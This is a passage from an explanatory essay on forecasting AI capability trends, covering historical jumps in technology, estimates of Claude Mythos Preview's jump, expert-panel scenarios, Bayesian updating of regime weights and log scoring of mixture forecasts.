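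One reply is that companies looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for other kinds of algorithms. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, according to Davidson, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

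Training also takes time. Large runs can last three months or more, which is longer than each doubling from the third onwards in the $r=1.4$ case above. Companies can keep improving a finished model with further training, and more efficient algorithms make each run shorter, but nobody knows how much these can reduce the delay. Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model in August, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

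## Model a sudden jump

A feedback loop speeds progress up step by step, but a large advance can also arrive all at once. As in the debate about takeoff, we can measure such a jump in years of progress at the old rate. If the record was $y_0$ at time $t_0$, a new system reaches $y_1$ at time $t_1$, and the trend was rising by $b$ a year, then the size of the jump is

$$J=\frac{y_1-y_0}{b}-(t_1-t_0).$$

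AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a record that had been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. If the next record, set five years later, is 800, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the five years prevents a long pause followed by ordinary catching up from counting as a jump.

### Jumps in the history of technology

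AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each new record, it judged whether past progress looked linear or exponential and then calculated $J$. It called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. The table shows five.

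| Event | Measure | Size of jump | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years | A cable replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 years | Germany wanted range more than accuracy |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 years | Planes finally had the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | A new source of energy and huge spending |
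| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 years | A new class of materials |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) traces some of these jumps to a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. But planes didn't have the range to cross until 1919, when they did it about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have seen this jump coming, and Grace thinks the same is true of intercontinental missiles.

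Jumps were most common in trends for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This suggests that a jump in AI is more likely on one narrow benchmark than on an index of many. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

As with the Industrial Revolution, the size of a jump depends on the trend curve it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier growth of warships better.

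About 32% of the trends in AI Impacts (2019) had at least one large, robust jump, but that figure is much too high for technology in general. AI Impacts gathered around 90 suggestions by asking people for examples of jumps, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs, and it treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. It lists 12 of them as having had a big jump and offers a guess that about four, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's quick judgements, mostly from reading Wikipedia, but the sample is much less biased.

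### From a rate to a yearly probability

If jumps arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is

$$P=1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The trends AI Impacts studied averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives a 0.1% chance of one in the next year and 1% in the next ten. But 1.4% of new data points in those trends were large, robust jumps. Epoch AI's list of reasoning models has about seven new records a year, and if each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one in a year is 9%. These two estimates from the same history differ by a factor of 90 because the first assumes that jumps depend on how much time passes, and the second that they depend on how many new records are set.

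*A prior for technological discontinuities* also estimates a 0.1% chance per year that a technology has a large, robust jump. Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year. That average leaves out every technology that never jumped, so the paper multiplies the 1% by a 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at all. For AI, the paper raises the two figures to 2% and 30% by judgement, which gives 0.6% a year.

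None of these rates is much use for forecasting AI, because they describe jumps of the wrong size. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. That is 11 doublings, which a trend that doubles every seven months would produce in six and a half years, too little for AI Impacts to count even as a moderate jump. A jump equal to 100 years of progress on the ECI would be 1,400 points.

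A forecaster of AI needs the rate of much smaller jumps, and AI's own short record is the best source. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* gives a formula for this situation. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the chance of at least one more in the next $t$ years is

$$P=1-\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}.$$

The ECI record goes back to March 2022, so $T$ is about 4.75 years. Reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points in 2024, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If that is the only jump of six months or more, the chance of another within a year is 32%. GPT-4, which led for almost a year, and Claude Fable 5.2 might also count. Counting all three raises the chance to 53%.

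A sudden jump equal to six months of progress would add about seven points to the ECI. The random-walk forecast for the end of 2027 already runs from 171 to 200, so a jump of this size doesn't need its own regime, but a two-year jump would. No model has clearly made a two-year jump, yet the formula still gives a 17% chance of one in the next year. Most of that probability comes from the record being short, and the history of other technologies is a good reason to use a much lower figure.

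A larger jump would also need a mechanism, such as a secret project with far more money than its rivals. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered a secret trillion-dollar project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Even this project would have put AI less than four years ahead, because training compute was growing so fast. Spending on AI computing is now close to $1 trillion a year, so nobody could secretly multiply it by 10,000.

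A sudden jump could also come from a simple idea that researchers have so far missed. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, but large jumps have still been rare.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted two lines to its AECI scores and tried three dates for the break between them. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. At the steepest slope, two months of progress equal about 8.6 months at the old rate. Subtracting the two months gives a jump of 6.6 months.

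The ratio varies so much because a line has to climb the whole jump between the break date and the newest model. If the newest model is $J$ months ahead and the break is $\Delta$ months before it, then

$$\text{slope ratio}\approx1+\frac{J}{\Delta}.$$

The 4.3 comes from putting the break at Opus 4.6, so it depends almost entirely on one new score. Putting the break at Opus 4.5, 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, gives 1.86 and a jump of 3.8 months. Anthropic later placed the model 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, a jump of about five months. So "eight months of progress in two" is the top of the range, and a jump of four to seven months is a fairer summary.

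The jump may have come from an unusually large training run. The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated it. Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty, and it had few tests hard enough to measure the model precisely. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than the public index.

As a commenter on Todd's post points out, those outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they aren't a second measurement, but they do allow a comparison with other companies. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports Naam's finding that Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, though Greenblatt doubts that the analysis means much. If Naam is right, the model was a jump over Anthropic's earlier models but not over the best models available from any company.

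A third possibility was that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic rejected this at the time. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they credited human research, though Anthropic kept the details secret. It also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift its staff reported. METR later gave AI more credit, but mostly for the months that followed.

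The evidence for a jump was stronger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, had pooled the available tests and put it less than one month ahead. Epoch AI says early comparisons could miss the jump because some testers had used a weaker, early version of the model, and because scores on several benchmarks were already near the maximum, which left less room to show a difference than on newer tests.

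### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only about one point above the old AECI line. It was a cheaper model that set no record, so its score gives little evidence about whether the frontier had returned to trend. Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test. Anthropic described its ability to do AI research as on the expected trendline and its hacking skills as only modestly better than Mythos Preview's. At that point, it was reasonable to think there had been a jump followed by ordinary growth.

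As of autumn, Anthropic's internal models had stayed close to the faster line. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. dprkay finds that the smaller Opus models have been improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Opus may be catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case its faster improvement is temporary.

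### How many models it takes to tell

With only one model after the break, a level shift and a slope change fit equally well. Suppose a model is $e$ points above the old line, and any slope change began $\Delta$ months before it. After another $s$ months, the two explanations predict

$$\text{level shift: } e,\qquad\text{slope change: } e\left(1+\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)$$

points above the old line. For Mythos Preview, with $e=5.8$ and a break at Opus 4.6, the predictions are 5.8 and about 41 points after a year.

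The next table shows how many times more likely the scores would typically be under a level shift than under the best-fitting slope change. It assumes that a level shift of 5.8 points happened and that new records arrive at equal intervals.

| Models after the first | Typical error of 1.2 points | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 6 | 2.2 |
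| 3 | 2,400 | 16 | 3.5 |

An error of 1.2 points matches the usual scatter around the ECI trend, but Anthropic's error bars for Mythos Preview were large, so the other columns are more realistic. With a typical error of two points, three more models are enough for fairly strong evidence, which would take about six months if a new record is set every two months. With an error of three points, it takes six or seven models. A jump combined with a smaller slope change, as dprkay proposes, takes even longer to identify.

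Until those models arrive, forecasters can get some guidance from past trends. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. She may be right, but the same trends contained 88 jumps, so as few as one jump in six may have come with a change of rate. The record temperature for superconductors rose 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 jump, up from 0.41, but after the *Great Eastern* was built, nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

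### Emergent abilities

Some researchers have argued that language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

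In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring rule often creates the sudden rise. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the rise mostly became smooth.

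The reply doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring rules.

The scoring rule may also be the right one. A program that is 90% correct may be useless, so someone forecasting when AI will write working programs should expect a fairly sudden rise. Tracking $p$ helps predict when that rise will come, much as tracking the range of planes would have helped predict the Atlantic flight.

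### Jumps in public releases

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to secure their software. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes the model as the first since GPT-2 that a company initially kept from the public altogether. When companies hold models back, the trend in public releases can differ from the trend in capability.

Suppose a company improves its models by 15 points a year and normally releases them after three months. If it holds one back for nine months, the public record stalls for an extra six months and then rises 7.5 points in a day. $J$ is still zero, because the jump only makes up for the pause. If research continues at the same pace, public scores get ahead of their old trend only when the usual delay shrinks. Releasing a model immediately, for example, would put them three months ahead.

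A forecast of capability should therefore date a model from when it first worked, if the company discloses that, while a forecast about ordinary users should start from general release. The model's effects may not follow either date. Epoch AI counted serious software vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May, while access to Mythos Preview was still restricted. Some of the increase came from Anthropic's commitment of up to $100 million in credits to the search. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

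## Weight the regimes and update the weights

A forecaster who has modelled a slowdown, a feedback loop and a jump still has to decide how probable each one is. The mixture forecast, $p(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$, is the average of the regimes' forecasts $p_k$, weighted by their probabilities $w_k$. Suppose a time horizon will grow at one of three constant rates over the next two years.

| Doubling time | Weight | Growth over two years | Contribution to the mean |
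|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 4 times | 1 |
| 4 months | 50% | 64 times | 32 |
| 2 months | 25% | 4,096 times | 1,024 |

The median is 64, the same as the forecast from the four-month trend alone. The mean is about 1,057, and 97% of it comes from the fast regime.

The median can stay the same even when a forecaster's opinion changes a lot. If the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of probability from the fast regime to the slow one, the median is still 64, while the mean falls to about 239. The median doesn't move because each regime here is a single exact number. If the growth under each regime has a typical error of 1.5 doublings, the same change lowers the median from 64 to about 22.

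The mean depends on the scale. Averaging the growth multiples gives 1,057, while averaging the number of doublings gives 6.5, or growth of about 90 times. Since capability has no natural unit, publishing the regimes and their weights is better than publishing either average alone.

### Decisions that depend on the median and on the tails

Suppose METR is designing tasks for the models of two years from now. If tasks that are one doubling too short are as bad as tasks that are one doubling too long, it should plan for the median. If being too short is worse, it should plan for a higher percentile:

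$$\text{percentile to plan for}=\frac{\text{cost of being too low}}{\text{cost of being too low}+\text{cost of being too high}}.$$

With the weights above, the best plan jumps from 64-fold growth to 4,096-fold once planning too low is more than three times as bad as planning too high. A forecaster who had extended only the four-month trend would see no reason to change the plan, whatever that ratio was.

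Safety decisions often depend on unlikely scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If slow progress is 40% likely and rapid progress 15%, the slow scenario adds 0.8 percentage points to the total risk, while the rapid one adds 1.5, almost twice as much, despite being less likely.

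For other decisions, such as budgeting for cybercrime, the weights hardly matter. In the same survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from slow to rapid raises the expected loss by only about $5 billion.

### Starting weights

A base rate is a reasonable starting point. Under the survival rule in Scott Alexander's post, a trend that began in September 2024 has about a one-in-three chance of changing before the end of 2027, which leaves two thirds for the current rate. The rule doesn't cover the direction of a change, so the forecaster has to divide the remaining third between faster and slower progress using evidence about causes, such as limits on spending or signs of a feedback loop.

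How well each model fits past data can then adjust these weights. With the BIC from the break tests, the adjusted weight is proportional to

$$w_k\,e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_k/2}.$$

Updating the weights works for questions about past regimes, such as whether the trend broke in 2024. It can't help with a regime that starts next year, because until then that regime and the current trend predict the same data. It also helps little with the trend's long-run shape, since a straight line and several accelerating curves fit the ECI almost equally well.

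Expert panels can cover some of this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and successful forecasters. It describes three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

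| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

(Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The moderate figures for them and for LEAP are what the other two leave over.)

The LEAP figures are easy to misread as the probability of each scenario. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the result, the average expert thinks that 23% of the panelists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid would answer 25%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the announcement presented the figures as plain probabilities, when panelists were only choosing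 the best match of three scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct that. Because panelists choose the best match, "slow" also includes a complete stop and "rapid" includes superintelligence.

These scenarios are levels of capability, while a regime is a rate of progress, so a forecaster can't simply copy the panel's numbers. The link between them is

$$P(\text{rapid by 2030})=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{rapid by 2030}\mid\text{regime }k).$$

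Suppose a forecaster gives slow, current and fast growth weights of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the chances of reaching the rapid scenario are 2%, 15% and 60% respectively. The weighted total is 21%, which is within the table's range. A forecaster whose total was 70% would need a good explanation of what the panels had missed.

The panels have been slow to catch up with events. In the slow scenario that Karger and colleagues used, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon at about a working week. The software part of the scenario already looks too pessimistic, although freelance jobs may be messier than METR's tasks and the scenario also covers robots and creative work.

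The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides a more direct test. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, as in the old trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same panel's median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 29 months, which would be a severe slowdown. Medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, but a panelist who gave both answers should be able to say what would cause the slowdown.

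Experts on a panel also disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. If those are shares of the variance, a forecaster who copied only a typical expert's uncertainty would use a spread about 71% as wide as it should be.

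How we combine experts' forecasts matters for the same reason. Suppose one expert is sure of a four-month doubling time and another is sure of 12 months. Over two years, the first predicts six doublings and the second predicts two. Averaging their medians gives four doublings, which neither expects. Averaging their probability distributions gives each prediction half the weight. Karger and colleagues use medians of the experts' percentiles for their main results, partly because of evidence that this is more accurate, and average the distributions to show disagreement. A scenario mixture should average the distributions, because its purpose is to represent the separate regimes.

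### Scenario sets without probabilities

Governments and international bodies mostly publish scenarios without weights. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slowing and continuing, but considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities because they think nobody can do so accurately. They add that the four scenarios don't cover every possibility and can follow one another, for example if AI advances quickly until 2027 and then plateaus.

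The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts the same four scenarios. It compares slowing progress to the discovery of antibiotics, continuing progress to Moore's law, and accelerating progress to DNA sequencing. It gives no probabilities either, and recommends that policymakers make contingency plans for several of them.

The OECD's scenarios have no weights, but they do have growth rules, so we can compare them with what happened. The table starts each rule from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes seven months.

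| Scenario | Rule | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at twice the starting horizon | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 8.4 hours |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 10 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 11 hours |

METR's actual figure was about 40 hours, well above all four scenarios. Starting from GPT-5's higher score on METR's enlarged suite raises the fastest path to about 18 hours, still less than half the actual figure. The scenarios allow the trend to change in different ways, but they all start from the same seven-month doubling time, so they share its error. A mixture needs to include uncertainty about the current rate as well as about how it might change.

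Hobbs and colleagues call the growth rules illustrative and the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the "accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but not until 2034 if each took 3% less.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios and treats their likelihoods as out of scope. It argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, and that scenarios are for testing whether a policy would hold up. This argument is good when one policy works in every scenario, but weaker when a policy helps in one and wastes money in another, because anyone choosing must then weight the scenarios, even if they don't write the weights down.

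Readers may also assign weights by accident when they treat every scenario as equally likely. Two of the five British scenarios have slowing progress, two have continued progress and one has a takeoff, so equal weights give slower progress 40% and takeoff 20%. Equal weights on the OECD's four scenarios give 50% to stalling or slowing and 25% to acceleration. The difference comes only from how each report divides its scenarios. The British scenarios also overlap by design, so a forecaster would have to redefine them, for instance as ranges of the ECI at the end of 2030, before giving them weights that add up to one.

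The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a middle course by writing four scenarios for 2030 and having workshop participants assign probabilities to specific questions based on them. Only five or six people answered the typical question, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

### How scenarios inflate probabilities

Writing detailed scenarios can distort the weights. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having experts work through possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. After imagining in detail how each future could come about, they gave higher probabilities to many of them, including unlikely ones. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

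A detailed story feels more plausible because each step makes the next easier to imagine, but every added step makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance of happening.

Making the weights add up to 100% is necessary but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to a slowdown, 50% to the current trend and 10% to a takeoff. After writing a long scenario about the takeoff, she raises it to 40% and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing the weights by their new total of 130% still puts the takeoff at 31%, about three times her original estimate. She would do better to write down the weights before the stories, describe every regime in equal detail, and then ask what new evidence justifies any change.

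Checks and training help somewhat. Karger and colleagues tested whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to one and whether their conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, and asked people to revise answers that failed. These checks made little difference to the combined forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between a probability and what happened. The training covered forecasting in general, so the result doesn't show how much it reduces the inflation from scenarios.

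Tetlock also found a mistake in the opposite direction, which Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes. Few experts spontaneously allowed for the possibility that their own view of the world was wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 90% chance if her model is right and 20% if it is wrong, and is 60% confident in the model. Her forecast should be

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=62\%,$$

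but many experts would say 90%. This is the mixture formula with two regimes, so a person who extends one trend and a person who believes in one takeoff model can both make this mistake.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

After a new observation $x$, each weight changes in proportion to how well its regime predicted it:

$$w_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

With two regimes it is easier to work in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one regime divided by its probability under the other.

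Suppose the ECI will rise by either 14 points a year, as it has since 2024, or 28. Both lines start from the same score today, and individual scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. If a new score falls exactly on the faster line, and the lines are $\Delta$ points apart by then, the likelihood ratio is

$$e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

| Time of the observation | Gap between the lines | Ratio in favour of 28 points a year | A 10% weight becomes |
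|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 4.6 to 1 | 34% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 457 to 1 | 98% |

Doubling the wait raises the ratio a hundredfold because the exponent depends on the square of the gap.

Real scores won't fall exactly on a line, so even if the faster rate is correct, there is a 19% chance that the score after three months will be closer to the slower line, which would lower the weight on the faster rate. After six months, that chance is 4%.

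People tend to change their minds less than this rule requires. Tetlock divided experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs about 19%. If the rule calls for a move from 10% to 34%, a typical fox would stop at about 24% and a typical hedgehog at about 15%.

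### Why real evidence is weaker

The 457 to 1 assumes that all the noise belongs to individual models. Some errors affect every recent model at once, for instance when new benchmarks favour the skills that developers are currently training. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the total variance rises from $2^2=4$ to $4+3^2=13$, and the ratio after six months becomes

$$e^{49/(2\times13)}\approx6.6.$$

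A 10% weight then rises to 42% instead of 98%. Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because averaging removes only the noise specific to each model. Even an unlimited number of models, all released after six months, would give a ratio of 15 to 1.

Selection can distort the evidence even more, and may reverse the conclusion. Suppose companies release five equally capable models after three months, and we look only at the best score. When the noise is 2 points, that score overstates the models' capability by 2.3 points on average. If it falls exactly on the faster line, the evidence favours the slower rate by 2.9 to 1, whereas ignoring selection would give 4.6 to 1 in favour of the faster rate. This is because the best of five is more likely to reach that score through luck on the slower line than with no luck on the faster line. The problem mostly goes away if the forecaster fitted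 the old trend to records chosen in the same way. It returns if companies start to release more models, or if a company publishes scores only when they are impressive.

The ratio also covers only the regimes on the list. Suppose a jump of exactly 7 points is possible too, and the starting weights are 80% for the old trend, 10% for the faster rate and 10% for the jump. A score on the faster line after six months is equally likely under the faster rate and the jump. With the original noise of 2 points, the old trend's weight falls below 1%, but the faster rate's weight rises only to about 50%.

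A regime with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so it is sensible to keep a few percent for "something else", with a very wide forecast. If every named regime predicts badly, that weight will grow, which shows that the list is incomplete.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually good record of its updates, because it published its reasons along with its dates. The table lists its forecasts since the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025 for two milestones: the full automation of coding and the full automation of AI research.

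| Revision | Change in the median | New data | New methods or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Three new models' time horizons | METR's revised task suite, a shorter assumed doubling time, a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | Uplift and revenue figures | Two more ways to set the requirement, and time for training runs |
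| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo from about the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Simple extrapolations, and a filter on the old model |

The April revision mixes all of these. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of new models and partly because METR's revised suite showed a faster trend. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

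A three-year horizon is roughly 12 doublings away from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, counting 2,000 working hours in a year. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings it forward by about 18 months, and then lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by about another six. Both reductions would be smaller in the AI Futures Model, which lets progress accelerate. But perhaps a quarter of Kokotajlo's revision came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires, which could not have come from measuring the trend.

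In August, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues mostly changed their method. They each weighted the time horizon, uplift and revenue as ways to set the requirement, which makes their forecast a mixture over methods. They reported slightly shorter timelines and slightly more confidence. They also clarified that the dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts that allow for regulation or pauses.

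The new evidence that mattered most in November was a 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. The model they used had given this a probability of less than 4%, so they discarded every simulated history that didn't match it. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because it implied slower growth in the speed-up. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

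Filtering is a crude version of the likelihood rule because it keeps the full weight of every run that matches and gives the rest zero. AI's part of the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, so a run with a speed-up of 1.4 should also get some weight. A better filter would weight each run by how probable METR's estimate would be if that run were true.

A more fundamental problem is that filtering still relies on a model that gave the actual outcome a very low probability. If a rival model had given the same outcome a 20% chance, the evidence would favour the rival by more than five to one, and some weight should move to it. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

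Other forecasters could make their revisions easier to judge by publishing, with each revision, the old method's result on the new data and the new method's result on the old data. Comparing these with the previous forecast would show how much the new data changed it and how much the new method did.

### Indicators that separate the regimes early

A good indicator is one for which the regimes soon predict different readings, compared with the noise. For two lines whose slopes differ by $\Delta b$ points a year, a score that falls exactly on one of them favours it by 10 to 1 after

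$$t=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\ln10}}{\Delta b}\approx\frac{2.15\,\sigma}{\Delta b}$$

years. With noise of 2 points, telling 28 ECI points a year from 14 takes just under four months. A slowdown takes much longer to see. If growth in compute halves and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, 14 points a year becomes about 10, and reaching 10 to 1 takes 14 months. To catch a slowdown early, forecasters should watch the inputs, since a company's spending on data centres shows up a year or two before the computing power does.

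| Indicator | Slowdown | Current trend | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in leading companies' compute | About twofold | Three- to fourfold | Three- to fourfold |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls more slowly | Falls at the current rate | Falls faster and faster |
| Speed-up of research due to AI | Steady or rising slowly | Steady or rising slowly | Rises clearly from one assessment to the next |
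| Success on a fixed set of real jobs | Gains shrink | Gains continue | Gains grow |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recommends watching algorithmic progress, real-world tasks, and the emergence of qualitatively new capabilities. The last is harder to use because almost any impressive release can look like a new capability in hindsight. The table has no early indicator for a sudden jump, and the best test for one is whether the next few models return to the old slope.

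Before the data arrive, the forecaster should write down how probable each possible reading is under each regime. Suppose she gives a slowdown a 20% probability, and thinks that compute growth below 2.5-fold in 2027 has an 80% chance under a slowdown and a 20% chance otherwise. Growth that low would raise the probability of a slowdown to 50%, and growth of 2.5-fold or more would lower it to about 6%. Fixing these numbers in advance stops her from deciding later that whatever happened was likely under her favourite regime.

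### Scoring a mixture

The log score used for the Olympiad bet also works for a whole mixture, with a probability density in place of the probability:

$$S=\log_2\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y).$$

Higher scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The next table gives the scores of three forecasts of growth over two years, measured in doublings. The first extends the four-month trend with a typical error of one doubling, and the second extends the same trend with a typical error of three doublings. The third is a mixture that uses the weights from the start of the section, with a typical error of one doubling in each regime.

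| Actual growth | Narrow trend | Wide trend | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | −12.9 | −4.2 | −3.3 |
| 16 times | −4.2 | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| 64 times | −1.3 | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| 512 times | −7.8 | −3.6 | −8.2 |
| 4,096 times | −27.3 | −5.8 | −3.3 |

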